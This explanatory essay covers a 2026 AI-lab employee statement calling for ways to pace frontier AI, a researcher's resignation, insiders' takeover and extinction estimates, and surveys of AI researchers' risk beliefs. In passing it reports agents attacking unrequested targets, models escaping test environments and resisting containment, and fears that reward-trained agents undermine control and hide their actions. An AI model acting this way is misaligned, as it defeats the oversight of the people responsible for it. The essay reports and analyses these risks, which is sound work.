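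Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unconvinced. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. He is right about short pauses. Altman said that the July incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and it did so without waiting for its competitors. But a company loses much less by pausing for a few weeks than for a year or two, so Sinofsky's point does not refute the argument about a long slowdown. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. His objection is weaker because the signers did not ask American companies to act alone.

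In July 2026 the signers made one request, that the United States government back international work on the technical methods and institutions people would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The pause letter had asked companies to stop at once and had left open how anyone would detect cheating. The 2026 signers wanted governments to solve that problem first and decide later whether to slow down.

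The statement doesn't name any tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz mentions research showing that someone with enough information about a model's computation can repeat it and get exactly the same result. An inspector might use this to check a company's account of what its chips had been doing. The policy analyst Tim Fist suggested starting with expertise inside government, more openness from the companies and stricter enforcement of chip export controls.

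Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Their published comments are more varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race "to survive". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed despite opposing a stop. Dean Ball had criticised the 2025 call for a prohibition because it did not explain how to carry one out. He had since joined OpenAI, and he also signed. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

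The list grew from 1,134 names on the first day to 1,224 the next and 1,324 within days. On the first evening, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees that LinkedIn showed for each company:

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
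| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are only a rough guide to opinion in the companies. The LinkedIn totals include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and many employees may not have heard of the statement on its first day. Mowshowitz observed that far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders. But about half of the signers in Trask's count worked at Anthropic, a company founded by people worried about AI. Mowshowitz found xAI, now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing.

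Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it, and Anthropic cited its own research on AI that improves itself. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Employees of these two companies were therefore hardly dissenting when they signed. Signing was closer to dissent at Meta, where the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day the company's chief scientist signed that the rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

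### The dispute over the wording

Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He welcomed *Pacing the Frontier* as progress but thought it understated the danger, and he went through it clause by clause. Mowshowitz published the criticism with his own replies.

The statement opens by saying that AI could bring a much better future, but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares found this a strange way to describe experts disagreeing over whether AI has a 2–20% or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. His ranges leave out experts such as LeCun, who put the chance near zero, but even the lower range would be enough to close a bridge. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening sentence was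 the statement's softest.

Soares also objected to the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspected the public would take the risks to be today's models breaking out of test environments, while some signers meant future machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz answered that the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because it let people support the request without agreeing on the danger. Soares thought the security measures and oversight mentioned in the same sentence would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz expected them to help a little, and thought campaigners could show later that they were not enough.

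Soares would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz also preferred this sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have lost the organisers many signatures. He praised the word "pace", which Soares considered evasive.

Mowshowitz is probably right about what it takes to get over a thousand employees and two companies behind one text. The drawback is that readers can't tell from a signature which danger the signer had in mind. The text is still more informative than the 22-word statement of 2023, because its signers name a mechanism, automated AI research, and agree that it could lead to a loss of control.

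A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the statement would achieve much. He argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, but that this one addressed a government that disliked leaving important decisions to international bodies.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) describes him as a safety researcher, but his work was on making models more capable. His main claims were:

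- Neither company acts responsibly. Both "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".
- The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and many executives express more fear in private than to the press.
- AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything", transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources.
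- Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but race anyway, because they believe that nobody else will act responsibly.
- Preventing a global race may require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

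Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition. He did not accuse either company of faking it, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) points out. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His charge of irresponsibility is therefore a judgement about the race itself, not a report of a hidden accident or broken rule that an investigator could look into.

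He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested, so he would not gain from a rise in the company's value. But he still held shares in OpenAI.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026) remarked in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that others had said much the same before. The blogger paddo (2026) argues in *I Agree With Jacob* that the posts spread because Coxon's colleagues publicly agreed with him, and compares them with Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which drew about 6 million views. He also notes that *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the first post. This suggests a planned launch, and Coxon's surprise at the response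 does not rule that out. Coxon told ABC that the moment had been "ripe", which, after the summer's security incidents, explains the response at least as well as paddo's account.

Forlini (2026) complained in *Fortune* that Coxon had not told people what to do. Coxon did have a proposal for governments and companies, but the criticism holds for ordinary readers, who have no power to impose a ban. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, the security writer Hamiel (2026) called the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and blamed it on the culture inside the companies.

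### What other insiders replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He later said he considered today's models low-risk and was worried about future AI that improves itself, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

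Zeteo collected other replies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said he would have given up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

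Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, counts Christiano among those who backed Coxon. But in his statement of 9 September, Christiano announced his new post at OpenAI and did not mention Coxon. He saw a meaningful risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and did not think the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

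| Person | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September | The same | Three years | 15% |
| Hinton, September | AI causes human extinction | Not stated | 10% a reasonable estimate |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | One year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

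Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning, but his own estimate of 10% covers ten years, a much longer period than Coxon's. If the risk were the same every year, that would amount to a little over 3% by the end of 2029. Christiano was estimating the chance of a loss of control, in which he thinks most people could die, not the chance of extinction.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) took Christiano's November figure from a podcast. The figure does not necessarily mean that his estimate had more than doubled in ten weeks, because in proportional terms 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%. As new reasons for concern, he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. In the same interview, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three unless the industry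 slowed down. By superintelligence he meant AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, according to the interviewer's summary, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

Christiano had warned in September that his numbers expressed subjective beliefs and did not come from a model that could produce precise estimates. The same must be true of Hubinger's, since nobody has a record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Christiano's reasons are more useful to an outsider than his percentages. For example, he shares Bengio's worry that training AI agents to seek reward could lead them to undermine human control, and thinks they might also hide what they have done. Researchers can test whether present models trained this way behave this way, but cannot yet test a superintelligence.

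The replies also support Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe. Mowshowitz called them a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves voice it once they see others doing so. Coxon told ABC that conversations about the big risks came up a couple of times a week in every part of the company. Several researchers at three companies, including one in charge of alignment science, have confirmed that such fears are widespread among the people they know. But Coxon wrote of "the people building AI" in general, and nobody who replied gave a count. People who agreed with him also had more reason to post that week than people who thought he was exaggerating.

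Many people also join Anthropic because they already fear AI, so fear is widespread among its staff partly because of who applies. This gives some support to Hamiel's explanation that the fear comes from company culture. His explanation can account for why insiders agree with one another, but it leaves Christiano's argument about training unanswered.

### How the companies answered

Neither company responded immediately. Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution".

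On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's July incident had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

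He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act on their own to any great extent, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair explanation of why he did not support the pause letter, and it also means that the value of a slowdown depends on what the companies do with the time.

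Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators get the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He emphasised that this did not mean halting training. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". To paddo, this was an empty gesture, because Coxon had proposed a temporary ban and Amodei meant to keep building. Coxon himself called the essay "a substantial step" towards what he wanted.

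Anthropic carried out part of the first step in October by giving employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them. Amodei's promise therefore had at least one result that outsiders could verify, though it did not slow anything down by itself.

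### Leaving or staying

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's job makes him a better witness than Coxon to how OpenAI handles safety, since he had to know what went into the reports. But outsiders would need to know what he had seen to judge whether the culture was "broken".

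On 8 October Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Hubinger had already chosen to stay at Anthropic, although he thought it had no adequate plan, and Christiano had joined OpenAI's board because he believed the company could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he was to strengthen the work of its Safety and Security Committee, which has formal authority to halt a model's release.

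The disagreement is partly about whether careful people can change a company from within. Some commenters under Christiano's statement feared that his board seat would make him less candid, and one resigned from a research community over the appointment. Two months later, speaking as a private citizen, Christiano said that developers should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect the algorithms from theft, which he thought would take months. So the board seat did not stop him from publicly criticising the industry, including OpenAI. If everyone who shares Bengio's priorities took his advice, the companies would lose some capable researchers, but the public would also lose most of the insiders who can report on unreleased models.

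### Limits on capability and fears about release

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, proposed that companies agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

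Such limits require a measurement, and they suggested one from Pachocki called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten on average, its perplexity is 10; at one in five, it is 5. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity on some agreed text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text. This last objection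 is serious because reinforcement learning is the training Christiano fears most, since he thinks it could teach agents to seek power.

Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Four months later they were publicly discussing one of the technical tools it had called for, without waiting for the government to organise the work. They had not agreed on a measurement, and neither company had committed to a numerical limit.

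On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

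The report doesn't give the number of employees behind the word "many", so readers can't tell how common the fear is. Its claim about the tests is more valuable than another p(doom), because it concerns models that already exist. Besides METR's team at Anthropic, four outside organisations now have agreements to assess OpenAI's work from within and publish what they find, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These assessors may be able to confirm or correct what employees have said about the models. Their findings could make Hubinger's forecast more or less plausible, but could not establish that the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10%.

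## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers include those who think the danger is nonsense, so readers can see what share of the respondents are worried, and how much. Lists of signatures leave those researchers out, and none of the insiders who backed Coxon in September 2026 counted the colleagues who disagreed with him.

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). He asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. These answers are hard to compare, because one person may call a 2% risk substantial while another may reserve the word for risks of at least 30%.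 Most later surveyors have therefore asked for a probability.

### Surveys that ask for a probability

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume that it will exist one day. Respondents assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, the 170 people who answered, 31% of those invited, gave 18% to the worst outcome and 13% to the next-worst, "on balance bad".

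The four groups they had invited gave very different answers:

| Group | Answers | Response rate | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 6% |

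Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so respondents from those conferences knew who was running the survey. These respondents also supplied two thirds of the answers. Their average works out at about 22%, against 7% for the other two groups, so the overall figure of 18% mostly reflects the opinions of conference-goers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), a later survey paper, similarly objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts in AI.

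AI Impacts avoided this problem by writing to everyone who had recently published at leading AI conferences and whose address it could find. It surveyed researchers from two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and from five conferences and a journal in 2023. It kept the question about five outcomes, but changed the label of the worst to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". It also defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third.

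| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | median 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | median 5%, mean 14% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | median 5%, mean 9% |

The mean of 9% in 2023 is very close to the 8% that the most-cited authors gave in 2013. It is half of Müller and Bostrom's overall figure from 2013, but that figure included conference-goers, who resemble the 2023 respondents much less than the most-cited authors do, so the drop doesn't show that researchers had become less worried.

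About 68% of respondents in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Dividing researchers into "doomers" and "optimists" therefore misdescribes many of them.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but appears not to have published the results, which it said in October 2025 were "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a Manifold bet on the result, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), postponed its deadline to wait for them. The latest published figures in the series therefore date from autumn 2023, before AI agents broke out of a test environment and AI systems began to settle famous problems in mathematics.

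### Three questions about extinction

In 2023 AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the period:

| Question | Cause and period in the wording | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
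| General | "future AI advances", no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100 years | "future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%. Because the wording includes permanent disempowerment, these are estimates of something close to existential risk as defined at the start, rather than extinction risk alone. AI Impacts says it does not know how respondents divided their figure between extinction and disempowerment. It suspects that extinction accounts for only a small part, because some respondents wrote in other disasters when given the chance.

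Researchers gave a median probability of 10% to such a catastrophe resulting from loss of control of AI systems, but only 5% to AI causing one in any way. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it covers loss of control along with every other cause. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual contradicted himself. But AI Impacts found the same gap in 2022, so it is probably a framing effect. Perhaps respondents who read about a specific cause found the catastrophe easier to imagine.

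The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The medians for the two questions AI Impacts asked in both years did not change, and the means moved by about one percentage point or less. If the letters changed researchers' estimates at all, the changes cancelled out. However, people like round numbers, and when many respondents answer exactly 5%, quite a few others can change their estimates without moving the median.

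The difference between median and mean also causes confusion, and a small invented example shows how it arises. Suppose ten researchers answer the general question as follows:

0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40%, 80%

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum, 159%, divided by ten, or 15.9%. AI Impacts obtained almost exactly these figures from 1,321 people. The single answer of 80% accounts for 8 of the mean's 15.9 points. Without it, the mean would fall to about 9%, but the median would still be 5%.

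The median better describes a typical researcher. But an official who trusts all ten equally and has no opinion of his own should use the mean, because each researcher, including the one who said 80%, then has a one-in-ten chance of having the best judgement. Neither figure shows how much the researchers disagree. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) re-examined the 2023 data and found that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%.

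### How much depends on who answers

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together specialists in various dangers and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. They exchanged arguments for months, with rewards for persuading one another, but this hardly narrowed the gap between the AI specialists and the superforecasters on the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. At the end, the AI specialists' median estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

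In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees a similar question. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Nobody answered less than 5%, the median in the AI Impacts sample. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and other causes. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

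| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |

The highest median in the table is more than sixty times the lowest. Some of this gap comes from the wording, since the researchers and the safety leaders were also estimating disempowerment. But the superforecasters and the AI specialists answered the same question, and their medians still differed about eightfold. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a higher median than any of these, in the 40–60% band, among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard.

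None of the four groups is neutral. Few people who consider the danger negligible make a career of preventing it, so high estimates from safety leaders are to be expected. People who publish at machine-learning conferences have chosen to build the technology, which may incline them toward lower estimates. Superforecasters have less of a personal stake, but they know less about AI. When a journalist reports the probability that "experts" give, the figure depends largely on which experts the journalist chose.

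### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who has led the series since 2016, answered its critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

Critics often complain that only a few people answered the questions about extinction. This looked plausible in 2022, when only 149 people received the general question and 162 the one about loss of control. AI Impacts replies that it sends most questions to random subsets to keep the survey short, and that in 2023 almost everyone who took part answered some version of the extinction question. On average, 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question had been the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

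#### People who did not reply

Nonresponse is a bigger problem, since 85% of the researchers contacted did not take part. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If all the nonrespondents had put the probability at zero, fewer than one in ten of the researchers contacted would have put it at 5% or more. Hardly anyone believes the nonrespondents are that uniform, but the response rate alone cannot rule it out.

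Müller and Bostrom had already encountered non-response in their survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of their conferences, refused to answer because he considered the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". They then chose 28 people who had not replied and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, which was too few to draw conclusions about the other non-respondents.

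AI Impacts tried to limit response bias in its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes and sent at least four reminders. It also compared public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69% and people in Asia 84%. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median risk estimate of 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in Europe and North America, so the lower response rate from Asia probably reduced the overall estimate a little.

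The survey's best evidence that activists did not produce its median comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken part in order to warn the public, and their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about a tenth of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest. But the same evidence weakens the survey as expert testimony, because many of the experts had hardly considered the question before they answered it. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a somewhat higher median, 9%, but they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

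The low response from industry makes it hard to test Coxon's claim that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the claim remains untested. AI Impacts found the same median of 5% in industry and academia, but "industry" covers far more than the frontier companies, and none of its extinction questions had a deadline earlier than 100 years.

#### Wording

Wording can strongly affect these respondents' answers about timing. In 2023 AI Impacts asked half of them in what year a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half how likely it was to be reached by a given year. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. AI Impacts also asked some people when machines could do every task better than humans, and others when machines could do every occupation. The combined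 forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, a gap of almost seventy years is hard to explain as considered opinion. Grace and colleagues think it is probably a framing effect, though they note that the surrounding questions also differed.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the persuasion tournament, found a far larger effect in a separate survey published in 2023. People asked for a percentage gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. College graduates' answers about existential risk from AI differed by nearly as much between the two methods.

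If AI researchers are equally suggestible, their 5% could mean almost anything. AI Impacts doubts this, arguing that someone who really means one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave answers of 10%, 20% or more, which can't all stand for tiny probabilities. And if reflection brought examples of rare events to mind, people who had thought more about the subject should have given lower answers, but they didn't.

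These are good reasons to think that respondents meant what they wrote, but they are less convincing evidence that respondents had a number in mind before they saw the question. Someone who thinks the outcome is unlikely but can't exclude it may find 5 a modest answer on a scale from 0 to 100, yet find 1 in 1,000 a bold one after a reminder about lightning. AI Impacts itself found that researchers considered a part more probable than the whole, which suggests that many made up their figure on the spot. The surveys support the claim that most researchers in the sample do not regard the risk as negligible, but they are not precise enough to distinguish 5% from 2%.

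#### Forecasting skill

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents have no special record as forecasters. The answers differ so much that most must be far from correct.

Researchers' predictions about AI's capabilities have changed quickly. Those surveyed in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of being able to write a bestselling novel by 2059. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that a separate group of 296, surveyed in 2019, gave the same odds for 2034. In the autumn of 2023, respondents expected it to take about 27 years to develop a system that could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics by itself, but by late 2026 AI had solved several. Some capabilities have therefore arrived sooner than researchers expected. This does not show that researchers have underestimated the danger, since a system can be more capable than expected and still follow instructions.

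Averaging many poor guesses can give an accurate answer if the errors cancel out, but people who have read the same newspapers may all err in the same direction. In an extreme example, Kauk asked 241 AI language models the general question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Their answers varied far less than people's do, but nearly a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, researchers or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models largely repeat what people have written. A chatbot's p(doom) therefore probably draws on these surveys.

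AI Impacts makes two replies to the charge that such forecasts are worthless. The first is that a government deciding whether to speed up or regulate AI is already relying on a guess about the future, so it may as well consult people who know the technology. This is true, but it leaves open how much weight their guess deserves. The second, stronger reply is that the surveys refute the common assumption that nobody who worked in AI took the danger seriously. That assumption was about what researchers think, so the surveys refute it even if researchers are bad at forecasting.

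#### Money and convictions

Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI, paid for the 2023 survey. A critic might suspect AI Impacts of giving its funder the alarming result it wanted. AI Impacts answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, and that it spent about $100,000 of it paying respondents in order to reduce bias. It is more reassuring that its researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, so that outsiders such as Kauk could recalculate the results.

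The surveyors' convictions seem a likelier source of bias than the money. Jan Brauner, a senior author on the 2023 survey, had helped write the 22-word extinction statement a few months earlier. People with such concerns decide which questions to ask and which results to put in the summary. But they also asked about false information, inequality and authoritarian rule, and reported that respondents were very worried about these too.

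### What researchers name without a prompt

A team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open-ended question: "What worries you most about AI?" More than 4,000 researchers from over 90 countries took part in the survey, and the team analysed 3,718 answers to this question. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team tried automated sorting but found that people picked up more of the nuances. She spent a summer reading the answers and did most of the work of assigning them to topics herself.

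Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk. Karanam put related worries into separate categories: the alignment and control of AI (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Counting all of these as worries about extreme risk would raise the share to at most 12%. That figure is probably too high, since "advanced AI" includes the answer "I think the most interesting one is AGI", but 3.4% may be somewhat too low.

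The survey also has weaknesses. AI Impacts reports that what appears to be the same survey had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Like AI Impacts, she has strong views on the subject, and she describes existential risk as an idea that grew out of a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology".

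The subtitle of Karanam's article answers the question in its title: "Our survey suggests not." Yet in 2023 between 38% and 51% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Both results can be right, because Karanam's survey didn't count a researcher's third or fourth worry. The percentages in Karanam's full list of topics add up to about 137%, so the average researcher named between one and two.

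Worries that nobody disputes disappeared in the same way:

| Worry | Share who named it unprompted (UCL) | Response to a direct question (AI Impacts, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| False information | 8.8% | 86% call it a substantial or extreme concern |
| Inequality | 3.8% | 71% call it a substantial or extreme concern |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | 38–51% give it a probability of at least 10% |

Rating a concern is different from estimating a probability, so the rows in the right-hand column are only roughly comparable. The share for false information is about ten times as large with a prompt as without one, and the share for inequality is almost twenty times as large. The figures for existential risk differ by a factor of 11 to 15. If the UCL survey showed that researchers don't worry about extinction, it would also show that they don't worry about inequality or about biased algorithms, which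 only 4.5% named.

A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and name something else as his main worry without contradicting himself. In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research.

The UCL result is good evidence about researchers' priorities. Researchers answering in their own words mostly talked about how people will use AI, and existential risk was not among the ten most frequent topics. AI Impacts' respondents, choosing from a list of eleven scenarios, put false information and the manipulation of public opinion at the top. The two teams disagree about the importance of existential risk, but both found that researchers' most widespread worries are about harms that are already observable.

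### What divides researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey by Severin Field, then a research fellow in Cambridge. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements and reported how well they knew certain technical terms. Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see future AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

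Field's respondents were split on questions close to the dispute between LeCun and Russell about the robot that fetches coffee. Thirty-five percent agreed that people can always turn AI off, while 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge. They agreed much more on what to do. About 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% considered such risks generally overstated. Evidently some respondents thought the risks were overstated but still deserved researchers' concern.

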